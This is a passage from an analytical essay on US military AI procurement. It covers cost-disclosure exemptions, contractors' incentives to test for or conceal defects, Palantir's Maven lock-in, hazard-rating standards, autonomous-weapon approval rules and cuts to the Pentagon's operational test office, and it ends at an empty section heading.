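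Congress has since opened several ways around the law, one of which is to raise the contract value at which it applies. This threshold was $100,000 in 1962 and had reached $2.5 million by late 2025. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, raised it to $10 million, but only for contracts made after 30 June 2026. That is a hundredfold increase since 1962, while consumer prices have risen about elevenfold. According to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), the old and new thresholds will probably coexist for years, because changes to older contracts generally still follow the lower one.

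A high threshold gives firms a reason to split sales into small lots. A firm selling $45 million of parts could take five orders of $9 million each and certify nothing. TransDigm, which makes spare parts for aircraft, is the usual example. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) reports that the company arranged for 95 per cent of its military contracts between January 2017 and June 2019 to fall below the threshold. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the threshold and other gaps in the law had let TransDigm make $20.8 million in excess profit.

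The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the military buys many spare parts in small quantities anyway. Boeing disclosed that 93 per cent of the military contracts it won in 2022 and early 2023 were also below the threshold. The excess profit is better evidence of harm to the taxpayer, but it does not suggest that TransDigm's parts were unsafe.

Splitting orders matters less for AI, because the larger AI deals usually avoid disclosure in other ways. The exemption for commercial items applies whatever the contract is worth. But the open market does little to hold down the price when the military version has few civil equivalents. Toh and Gledhill report that Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the Pentagon classed the engine as commercial. Anduril says it builds its underwater drones from off-the-shelf components. That may be true, but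 officials can learn little about what an armed drone should cost from the price of a camera or a motor.

Section 1826 of the 2026 act added an exemption based on the seller rather than the product. It frees "nontraditional defense contractors" from providing certified cost data on Pentagon contracts. The term covers any firm, new or established, that has not in the past year worked on a contract subject to full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards, the government rules on how contractors assign their costs. Commercial sales and other transactions do not bring a firm under those standards, so a firm that sells only in these ways can keep its nontraditional status however much it sells. The act also doubled the threshold for full coverage to $100 million. Toh and Gledhill thought that Microsoft and Anduril might qualify as nontraditional.

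They were writing in October 2025 about the Senate's bill, which would also have required the Pentagon to treat everything such firms sell as commercial. *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (Prince, Ramish and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's account of the final text, describes a broad exemption that does not depend on the commercial label. The exemption also covers several rules on accounting systems and the government's cost principles, which set out which costs a contractor may charge. According to RSM's *When nontraditional becomes strategic*, a senior official can still impose the old requirements, but must justify this in writing and notify Congress within 60 days.

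The loss of the cost principles creates a problem for safety spending that is separate from overcharging. The Pentagon could pay a new AI firm separately for extra testing through a small cost-plus contract, which would bring *s* down to 0 for that work. But the usual rules on whether a cost is reasonable and belongs to the contract would no longer apply. Prince and colleagues ask whether those rules will disappear for such firms or whether auditors will try to rely on them anyway. Daniel Ramish, one of the lawyers, said in Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025) that the Pentagon would need to write new and presumably much simpler rules. Until it does, cautious officials may avoid cost-plus contracts with these firms.

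Other transaction agreements also fall outside the disclosure law and the statutes that promote competition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that Pentagon awards under them grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, or about 33 per cent a year. According to Toh and Ayoub, most of the money has gone to established prime contractors rather than the newcomers Congress had in mind. About half of the agreements go to consortia, groups of companies that bid together, and the public record does not always show which member does which work.

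Other changes in the 2026 act have a similar effect. Before the Pentagon buys anything non-commercial, an official must state in writing that no suitable commercial product exists. Commercial solutions openings, formerly limited to innovative products, now cover all commercial products. GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* also lists an increase, from $10 million to $100 million, in the contract value above which officials need higher approval to award a contract without competition.

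### What the buyer cannot see

An official who buys under one of these exemptions still has to decide whether the price is fair. The official can look at past prices and rival products, and can ask the firm for uncertified cost data. Past prices and rival products are little help with a new kind of software that few firms make, and Toh and Gledhill warn that firms can easily manipulate uncertified data.

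The buyer also can no longer see how much the firm plans to spend on testing. Suppose two firms each quote $50 million for a program that finds vehicles in drone footage. One plans to spend $8 million on testing it in snow, in smoke and against decoys, and the other plans to spend $1 million. Certified data would probably show the difference in the engineers' hours, and an official could ask about it. Without the data, the firm that plans less testing can keep the extra $7 million.

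Certified data would help only partly. They show what a firm expects to spend when it agrees the price, and under a fixed price it can spend less afterwards. They also don't show whether the tests were good. An official who wants to know whether a program works in snow would learn more from the test results, or from running the program on snowy footage, than from invoices. Toh and Gledhill recommend that the military negotiate access to the data it needs for testing, which would address safety more directly than a lower disclosure threshold.

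As the previous section explained, a firm that discloses its costs and tests more may get a higher cost estimate, and so a higher profit, the next time it negotiates with the Pentagon. A firm exempt from disclosing its costs cannot gain in this way. It can still charge more for a safer product, but only if the buyer can tell that the product is safer.

### The case for company-funded products

Anduril presents itself as a maker of products rather than a traditional contractor. It uses investors' money to develop products it expects the armed forces to want, then sells them at a fixed price, so investors rather than taxpayers lose the money if a product fails. Its executives argue that cost-plus contracts pay firms to take longer and spend more, whereas a company spending its own money has a strong incentive to finish quickly and build something that works.

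Supporters of the new exemptions add that cost rules keep such firms out of the market. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* welcomes the lower barriers to entry and the smaller risk of audits and fraud claims over accounting technicalities. The Pentagon's acquisition strategy of November 2025 attributes slow contracts to the Truth in Negotiations Act and would leave cost and quality largely to "competitive pressures of the market".

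Toh and Gledhill reply that there is little evidence that disclosure causes the delays. The Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts did not require certified data, and some of the delay comes from contractors who are slow to hand data over. Toh and Gledhill also doubt that competition will keep prices fair, since the military buys a growing share of its AI without competition. They have the better evidence on price. The inspector general has issued more than 20 reports of overcharging since 1998, and in one 2024 case Boeing charged more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser. But a data requirement that applies to few contracts can still deter the firms it would affect, so the small number of such contracts does not settle whether the requirement keeps newcomers away.

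The case for company funding is stronger on safety than these disputes over price suggest, because the buyer can test the product before committing to it. The Air Force signed the KC-46 contract before Boeing had built the tanker, and then had to accept its faulty cameras. A buyer of a finished drone can fly it first and decline to buy it. If the drone crashes during a demonstration, the maker loses the sale. For faults of this kind, *d* is close to 1 and *V* is the whole order, so the firm has good reason to find them even though it pays for all the testing itself.

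Some faults, however, will not show up in a demonstration. A navigation program may fail only when an enemy jams its signals, and a target-recognition program may fail only in a city that was not in its training data. The maker pays the full cost of looking for such faults, and no buyer will notice if it doesn't look. The condition for safety spending is then at least as hard to meet as it was for the fixed-price firm in the previous section.

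The buyer also has to know what it needs. In 2018 the Army hired Microsoft under an other transaction agreement to develop headsets that overlay information on a soldier's view, and the spending ceiling eventually reached $22 billion. In 2022 the inspector general found that officials had not defined how well the headset had to satisfy its users. Most soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment, according to a member of Congress. By 2025, when Anduril took over as the lead contractor, the Army had spent about $1.5 billion without finding an effective prototype. The government paid for this development, but a headset developed with a company's own money would have been judged against the same undefined standard.

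Self-funding also makes delay expensive. Suppose a young company spends $5 million a month on staff and premises while it waits for its first sale. The $10 million test campaign from the previous section would take three months, so it would really cost the company $25 million. If the campaign cut the risk of failure from 5 to 2 per cent, it would be worth running only if a failure cost the company more than about $833 million, compared with $333 million without the delay. The delay matters little to a cost-plus firm, because the government keeps paying its engineers. The monthly bills that drive the speed Anduril's executives praise also put pressure on a self-funded firm to skip the test.

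A high valuation works against this pressure. If a public failure took 1 per cent off Anduril's $60 billion valuation, its owners would lose $600 million. That would justify the $10 million campaign, but not if the campaign also delayed the first sale by three months. If only three in ten failures became public, which is possible when the military keeps its operations secret, the owners' expected loss would be too small to justify the campaign even without the delay.

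Anduril no longer quite fits this example, because it has revenue from other products to carry it through a delay and also takes government money for development. Toh and Ayoub list a December 2023 agreement to develop underwater vehicles, under which the Pentagon had committed $138 million. The example better fits a start-up with one product and a year's cash, and the exemptions are meant to attract more such companies.

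Releasing a product early can also make it safer, if the firm learns from failures that do little harm. Anduril's drones have crashed in Army and Air Force tests, and an exercise with naval drone boats running on Lattice led to a halt for safety reasons. Anduril said it later fixed the problem with the boats, and stressed the value of catching faults in controlled settings. This is a reasonable defence of crashes on a test range, where the firm loses a drone and some time. When the same fault first appears in combat, most of the harm falls on soldiers and civilians, and *V* does not include that harm.

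## Follow-on work and the incentive to report or hide defects

The Pentagon usually spends more on producing a weapon than on developing it. The firm that wins the development contract normally goes on to build the weapon, and often to upgrade it and supply its parts. This follow-on work can be the largest part of *V*, which gives the firm a reason to prevent defects but can also give it a reason to keep quiet about those it has already found.

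### The prize for winning a programme

William Rogerson's *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (1989) explains why production is so profitable. Dominy, Arnold and colleagues restate his account in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (2011), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. The Pentagon typically holds one competition, for the contract to design the system in detail and build test models. It then buys the system from the winner in yearly lots for as long as 20 years. It usually pays a fixed price for each lot, and no rival bids.

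Under a fixed price the firm keeps whatever it saves. The Pentagon bases the price of later lots on what earlier ones cost, but it has to negotiate each lot before it knows the previous one's cost. Savings therefore take one to two years to lower the price. Suppose the maker of the navigation system charges $200 million for each lot and finds a way to build it for $20 million less. If the Pentagon lowers the price only after two lots, the firm earns an extra $40 million. A firm that keeps finding savings can earn its investors more, year after year, than equally risky businesses would.

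Rogerson regards this excess profit as a prize that the Pentagon has to offer if it wants firms to innovate. He used stock-market data to estimate the prizes on twelve large aerospace projects and found that they were large. When a firm wins a competition, its market value should rise by roughly what investors think the prize is worth, less the amount they had already expected. The estimates therefore measure investors' expectations at the time, which may differ from the profits firms later made.

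Dominy and colleagues take "innovation" in this theory to mean whatever the Pentagon wants, since a firm wins and keeps the prize by meeting the buyer's definition of success. A buyer who cares most about range and early delivery will mostly get those. The prize also rewards a firm for cutting an inspection step as well as for buying a better machine, because the firm keeps the savings from both.

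Rogerson (1992) pointed out in *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* that the Pentagon's profit rules do not openly recognise payments of this kind. An official who sees a high profit on a later production lot may therefore mistake it for overcharging and negotiate it away, which would remove the incentive.

The prize can make safety work worthwhile for a firm that would otherwise skip it. Suppose a serious failure would cost the navigation firm $200 million in damages and reputation, and the firm expects $500 million of profit from production. If a failure always ended the programme, *V* would be $700 million. The $10 million test campaign, which cuts the risk of failure by 3 percentage points, would save the firm $21 million on average, so the firm would run it even under a fixed price. If the buyer cancelled after only one failure in five, *V* would be $300 million and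 the test would save $9 million on average, so the firm would skip it. The test pays only if more than about 27 per cent of failures lead to cancellation.

### Reporting a defect before a production decision

Suppose instead that the firm finds a defect shortly before the buyer decides whether to start production. If the firm reports it, there is a 20 per cent risk that the buyer cancels and the firm loses the $500 million. The firm also has to pay $15 million for a fix, so reporting costs it $115 million on average.

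If the firm says nothing, there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody discovers the defect later, which would cost the firm $300 million. This is less than the whole prize because the firm would already have earned its profit on several lots and the buyer would be reluctant to scrap systems already in service. Silence therefore costs the firm $90 million on average, which is less than the cost of reporting. If the chance of discovery were 60 per cent, silence would cost $180 million on average and reporting would be cheaper. The two cost the same when the chance of discovery is about 38 per cent.

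| Chance of later discovery | Risk of cancellation after a report | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | $115 million | $90 million | Silence |
| 60% | 20% | $115 million | $180 million | Reporting |
| 30% | 10% | $65 million | $90 million | Reporting |

The chance of discovery depends largely on whether anyone independent of the firm tests the system. A buyer can also make reporting less risky for the firm, as the last row shows, but a firm that rarely loses a programme has less reason to prevent defects. The buyer does better to be lenient about defects that the firm reports and harsh about those it hides. If discovery of a hidden defect cost the firm $500 million, the firm would do better to report whenever the chance of discovery was above 23 per cent. The firm has to believe beforehand that the buyer will be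 lenient, which is difficult when the buyer has good reason to reconsider the programme once it learns of a defect.

A duty to report defects can also discourage a firm from looking for them, unless the contract requires it to search. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, a defect the firm never finds costs it $90 million on average, while one it finds and reports costs $115 million.

Rogerson's theory is about innovation, and applying it to hidden defects is an inference that none of this evidence tests. Firms also care about their reputation as reliable suppliers, and Dominy and colleagues list "the instinct to do a good job" on work that matters to national security among the reasons contractors perform well. Many engineers would report the defect even if their firm stood to make more money by hiding it.

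Officials can have similar reasons to keep quiet. Rogerson (1994), in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, considered incentive problems inside the government as well as between the government and its suppliers. A programme manager who has defended a system for years may not welcome news of a defect just before the production decision, so a firm can report a problem to its immediate customer without the news reaching anyone who might stop the programme.

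### When the buyer cannot walk away

The prize gives a firm a reason to be careful only if the firm can lose it. In their short summary of *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition*, Dominy and colleagues conclude that the incentive is proportional to the Pentagon's ability to put the later profit at risk. The Pentagon pays the prize lot by lot, so it can buy fewer units, end the programme early or bring in a second manufacturer and make the two compete for each year's lot. More often the threat comes through the budget, when one of the armed services decides a system has become too expensive and buys more of a substitute.

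Two of their cases involved this kind of threat. The C-17 transport aircraft was in serious trouble in the early 1990s. The Pentagon considered buying an existing type of aircraft instead and capped its order at 40 until the maker improved. It ordered 80 more C-17s in 1995. In the Joint Tactical Radio System, a programme to replace military radios, the pressure came from a radio that another company had developed privately and that some people thought good enough.

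Satellite makers don't face this pressure. The Pentagon buys only a few satellites at a time, usually under a single contract for both design and construction, so the maker has no later lots to lose. Dominy and colleagues found that bidders for satellites tended to propose radical designs and optimistic schedules that proved unachievable. This fits the theory, but satellites are also unusually hard to build and their makers usually work under contracts that reimburse costs, and there are too few cases to separate these explanations.

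Military AI has one clear example of a firm losing follow-on work. The Army took its headset programme away from Microsoft, which was fairly easy because soldiers did not yet depend on the headsets. The Air Force was in a weaker position with the KC-46 and kept accepting the tankers despite their faulty cameras.

A buyer loses its power over a firm when no other firm can do the work, when changing suppliers would be very expensive, or when the buyer cannot do without the system while a replacement is built. Suppose the navigation firm's buyer is so dependent that it would cancel after one report in fifty, and that a hidden defect discovered later would cost the firm $60 million instead of $300 million. Reporting would now cost the firm $25 million on average, while silence, with a 30 per cent chance of discovery, would cost $18 million, so the firm would still say nothing. It would also skip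 the $10 million test, because the small risk of cancellation adds only $10 million to *V*.

### Palantir's agreement with the Army

Palantir wrote its software first and earns follow-on revenue by renewing licences and selling new ones, rather than by winning one development competition and then supplying yearly lots. An extra licence costs little to supply, so each additional user is very profitable. Palantir does not have to certify its costs, so it can keep savings until the Army negotiates a lower price, whereas a missile maker would have to hand them over after a year or two.

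The 2025 agreement combined much of this business, replacing 15 contracts that Palantir held directly and 60 related ones (U.S. Army, 2025). The Army expected to avoid resellers' fees and receive bulk discounts, and other parts of the Pentagon may also buy through the agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) notes that the deal came four months after the Army abruptly cancelled plans for another software purchase, also worth $10 billion.

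The Army denies that the agreement ties it to Palantir. Danielle Moyer, who runs the contracting office that made the deal, said in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) that the Army must spend only a minimum amount, which she did not disclose. If a better deal or another competitor appears, she said, "we can come off it without any repercussions". The Army can also order individual products instead of whole packages. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said in Defense One's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025) that the Army was working on similar agreements with other vendors.

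Moyer's reply is good on the terms of the contract. Ordering item by item resembles paying the prize lot by lot, and a single agreement could strengthen the Army's position, because a scandal over one Palantir product would put sales of all the others at risk. But she does not address the cost of retraining staff and rebuilding connections to other systems, which the Army would have to bear whatever the contract allowed.

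### Maven's permanent budget line

The Maven Smart System has become harder to give up since then. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for it worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make it a "program of record", a long-term programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He also told them to move all Maven contracts onto the Army's Palantir agreement.

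DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to spend $103 million in fiscal 2025 on the budget programme that pays for Maven, and $240 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon asked Congress for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, including over $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven, and plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the next four years. These requests total at least $9.6 billion over five years, though some of the money would go to cloud computing and to other companies that build applications for Maven.

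Feinberg justified the change partly on safety grounds. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he wrote that it would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and make clear who is accountable for performance. If it does, the chance of discovering defects should rise. But the change also makes cancellation less likely. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get within the DOD". Long-running programmes can still be cancelled, as the Army's Comanche helicopter was in 2004 after two decades of work.

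Use in war has made Maven harder to replace than its budget alone would. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven and a companion data system in his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the campaign against Iran. "The question now is not whether it works," he wrote, but how to extend it to more than three million users. The number of targets struck measures speed, not how many strikes were mistaken. Still, a commander who relies on the system every day would find it very hard to switch it off over a defect that had not yet caused visible harm.

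The Pentagon also funds some Palantir services with little description of what it is buying. In August 2026 Feinberg told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir services through March 2027 but did not name the products (Vincent 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department routinely issues such memos for many companies, but declined to name another one. It is difficult to show that a product has a defect if nobody has written down what it should do.

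### Does Maven lock the Pentagon in?

Buyers use "lock-in" for two problems, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a journal on defence and foreign affairs. A buyer may be stuck with one vendor, which can then raise its prices, or with that vendor's technical design. Maven could cause both problems through the way it stores data, the training it requires and its connections to other systems.

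Training is probably the smallest obstacle to replacing Maven. The Army has begun to build Maven into its schools, and *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army) describes plans for a standard eight-hour course for operators. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Eight hours for each of them comes to about 400 working years, and the US military could repeat that training for a rival product. The procedures that headquarters develop around the software would take longer to replace.

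Integration is a bigger obstacle. Stanley says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Once those systems are gone, the military has nothing to fall back on while it looks for a new supplier. The budget also pays other companies to write applications that run on Maven, which spreads the work among more firms, but all of those applications might need rewriting if Maven were replaced. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the main platform for commanding US forces "would lock them in for a decade".

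The two sides mostly address different questions about data formats. In a 2017 presentation, Palantir called its product "a fully open, interoperable platform", and an Army notice about the 2025 agreement, republished by BidNet Direct, promises consistent Army rights over data and an open system design. Palantir has more recently referred questions about Maven to the Pentagon. This openness means that other software can connect to the platform and that the Army owns its records. It does not ensure that the Army could move the links between those records, or the steps that officers follow to approve a target, into another company's product. Toh and Ayoub also question whether the Pentagon can get enough data out of proprietary systems to monitor how well they work. If it can't get that data, dependence on the supplier lowers the chance that defects are detected as well as the risk of cancellation.

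Another essay in War on the Rocks argues that every technical choice brings some lock-in, even software that an agency writes itself, so officials should concentrate on the cost of switching. That is a sensible standard, but the Pentagon has published no estimate of the cost of leaving Maven. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is in a legal dispute with Palantir over an intelligence system, described a different design to Axios for *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026). It said it had built the system mainly from off-the-shelf commercial software with a modular, open structure.

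A battlefield network that Anduril, Palantir and other firms are building for the Army is a partial test of how a known defect affects a supplier's business. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer wrote in an internal memo that the first version should be treated as "very high risk". She warned that the Army could not control who saw what or see what users were doing, according to the Reuters story *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army*. Palantir's shares fell by more than 3 per cent the morning after the memo became public, Asianet Newsable reported, though share prices move that much for many reasons. Both firms kept their place in the project. In June 2026 the Army settled on a common data design for the network that includes Anduril's Lattice and components from Palantir, according to Bennet (2026), in *Anduril, Palantir Help US Army Achieve Data Baseline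 For NGC2 Modernization*. The Army may have kept the firms because they fixed the faults or because it had no better choice.

The laboratories whose language models run inside such platforms are easier to replace. DefenseScoop reported that after blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October 2026. A laboratory can therefore lose its follow-on work within months, which in Rogerson's theory gives it a strong reason to satisfy the buyer. But Anthropic lost its place because it refused to drop limits on the use of its models, not because of a defect, so its rivals have learned more about the consequences of refusing the Pentagon than about those of supplying an unsafe model.

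## Who tests military AI and what the tests have found

Whether a firm gains by hiding a defect depends on *d*, the chance that somebody else finds it. Government testers usually do this for military AI, so *d* depends largon the quality of their testing. The $10 million test campaign in the earlier illustration saves the firm $6 million on average if every failure comes to light (*d* = 1), but only $3 million if half of them do (*d* = 0.5). A firm that bears 20 per cent of the cost pays $2 million and would run the campaign in both cases. A firm that bears 50 per cent pays $5 million and would run it in the first case but not the second.

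A failure counts as detected only if someone uses the system in the conditions that trigger the fault, notices that something went wrong and traces it to the firm. If the chances of these three steps are 80, 90 and 70 per cent, the chance of detection, *d*, is about 0.5. Failures in AI systems are especially hard to trace. When a language model inside Palantir's platform produces a misleading summary, the cause may be the model, the platform, the data or the way an officer phrased the question.

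### From the maker's tests to a realistic trial

The company that makes an AI system tests it first. A maker of image-recognition software checks how many pictures the program labels correctly, using pictures that were not used in training. A laboratory runs a language model through large sets of questions and pays people to try to make it misbehave. The maker knows the system best, but it also chooses the pictures and questions, and under a fixed-price contract each extra one reduces its profit.

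In developmental testing, the military's engineers, often working with the firm, check whether the system meets its specification. They work in laboratories and on test ranges, where they can change one condition at a time. This matters for AI because a system can perform much worse in some conditions than it does on average. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that people identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has changed much since then, but nobody has published comparable figures for the current version.

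In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. Each service has a test organisation that is separate from the officials who buy the system. US law bars the contractor's employees from trials of major weapons, except in jobs they would also do in combat. A service cannot move such a weapon into full production until the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported on the results. Congress created the director's office in 1983, after scandals that included the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The office approves the test plans and reports the results to Congress.

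This sequence was designed for large weapons programmes, and much military AI does not go through all of it. The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and equipment it wants in service within a few years. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The letter draws on a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review, which also raised the possibility that the services were using the route to avoid operational testing.

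Government testing can lead a firm to test less. If government engineers would catch two-thirds of the faults that the $10 million campaign would find, the campaign cuts the remaining risk by only 1 percentage point instead of 3. It then saves the firm at most $2 million, so a firm with a 20 per cent share no longer gains by running it. The public is still safer than it would be with no government tests, but the government is doing work the firm might have done itself.

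### Rating hazards

US military engineers use a 2012 standard called MIL-STD-882E to judge whether a system is safe enough. They list the ways the system could cause harm and rate how severe and how likely each harm would be. The two ratings together give a level of risk. Harm is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and negligible if it would cause only a minor injury or less than $100,000 of damage.

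| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

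If engineers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a drone's motor will fail during the drone's life and drop it on someone, the risk counts as serious. Adding a backup motor that cuts the chance to 1 in 10 million lowers the risk to medium. The programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a more senior official must approve a serious one, and the service's top acquisition official must approve a high one. Engineers are supposed to remove a hazard by design if they can, and to rely on warnings and training only when nothing better is practical.

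Past failures of one program are a poor guide to the next, so for software the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the program has. If a program can fire a weapon by itself and a mistake could kill, engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the program only gives an operator information for a decision, they may be able to skip the analysis of design and code.

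Both methods are less reliable when software learns its behaviour from data. An engineer who reads a neural network's code can learn how it does its arithmetic but not why it mistakes a bus for a tank, because the mistake comes from millions of numbers set during training. The lighter treatment of advisory software also depends on the operator catching its errors, and an officer who has to approve dozens of suggested targets in an hour may catch few of them.

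Testing can establish a program's reliability only within limits. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 decisions therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and showing less than one error in a million takes about 3 million. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. A program that errs once in 1,000 decisions and examines 10,000 vehicles a day will still make about ten mistakes a day.

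Updating a military AI system can make earlier test results obsolete. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons require new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Under a fixed-price contract, a laboratory that replaced its model every few months would have to pay for new tests each time. It could save money by leaving the military on an old model or by arguing that the change was too small to require new tests.

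### Approval of autonomous weapons

Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human input. Most such weapons must pass a senior review as well as the ordinary tests. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development starts. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the acquisition chief must then approve it before it reaches troops. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

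A firm could lose its whole production order at the second approval, which should give it a strong reason to find faults early. But few weapons seem to have reached that stage. In 2023 Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement implying that no system had yet had to go through the review, either because none qualified or because the deputy secretary had waived it. Later statements were more ambiguous. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

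A firm can also design a product to stay outside the review. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and normally does not need the review, even if the operator does little more than press a button. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that suggests targets to an officer probably falls outside it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring more of this market under the review, although it might overload a process that depends on three very busy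 officials.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In the same order he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks of an update that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Gallego 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

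### A smaller test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He also ended its contractor support and put its senior civilian executives on leave. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says the reorganization will remove work that the law does not require and save more than $300 million a year.

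Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down 89 of those posts by area. The total across these areas was 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The recovery is uneven, with the cyber team at 9 posts, down from 10 before the cut, and the land warfare team at 5, down from 19. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because the services had cancelled or merged some of them.

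The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some in fields they did not know well, and thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented" shortcomings. For about two months they also could not use the central store of test data, which the Institute for Defense Analyses manages. People who have lost most of their colleagues are likely to be pessimistic, and GAO did not name a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would once have caught. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the Pentagon has offered little evidence to support its position. By May 2026 it had not sent Congress a required report on how the cut affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

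The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, but it also creates an alternative test pathway, meant to let selected programmes test faster than the usual sequence allows. This could suit AI, which changes too often for one large trial at the end. Whether the pathway lowers *d* will depend on who selects the programmes and whether independent testers can still see the raw results.

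The office published a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, five months before the cut, and does not seem to have published anything comparable since. Its public annual reports, which described the faults it had found in particular weapons, were no longer on its website by 31 July 2026. When only officials can read about a failure, the firm may still lose military orders, but its investors and civil customers are less likely to react.

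### The Army's headset

Microsoft's augmented-reality headset for the Army is the best-documented case of military testing of a commercial technology company's product, though it is mainly a display and AI plays a small part in it. Microsoft adapted it from the HoloLens, which it sold to businesses, to show soldiers maps, night vision and the positions of their comrades.

The Army regularly surveyed soldiers who had tried the prototypes, but the inspector general found in 2022 that it had set no pass mark, so no survey result could count as a failure. The inspector general warned that the Army might waste almost all the money allowed under the spending ceiling on equipment that soldiers would not want to use, and recommended that it define clear measures before buying more.

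The operational test office ran a realistic trial a few weeks later. Most of the soldiers reported physical problems, including headache, nausea and eyestrain. Bloomberg reported that more than 80 per cent of those who felt discomfort did so within three hours. On one live-fire course, soldiers hit fewer targets and took longer with the headset than with their existing equipment. Microsoft replied that working closely with the Army had let it build and modify the headset quickly, and that it was going ahead with the first production units.

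Congress then refused most of the money the Army had requested to buy more headsets, but provided $40 million to develop a better version. After Anduril took over in 2025, Microsoft continued to supply cloud computing. That autumn the Army paid Anduril and a smaller company, Rivet, to develop competing successors.

The trial worked as expected under the theory, because the soldiers' illness was easy to notice and only the headset's maker could be blamed for it. But the trial came four years after the first contract, and the test office was involved only because it had chosen to monitor this fast-track programme.

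### The battlefield network

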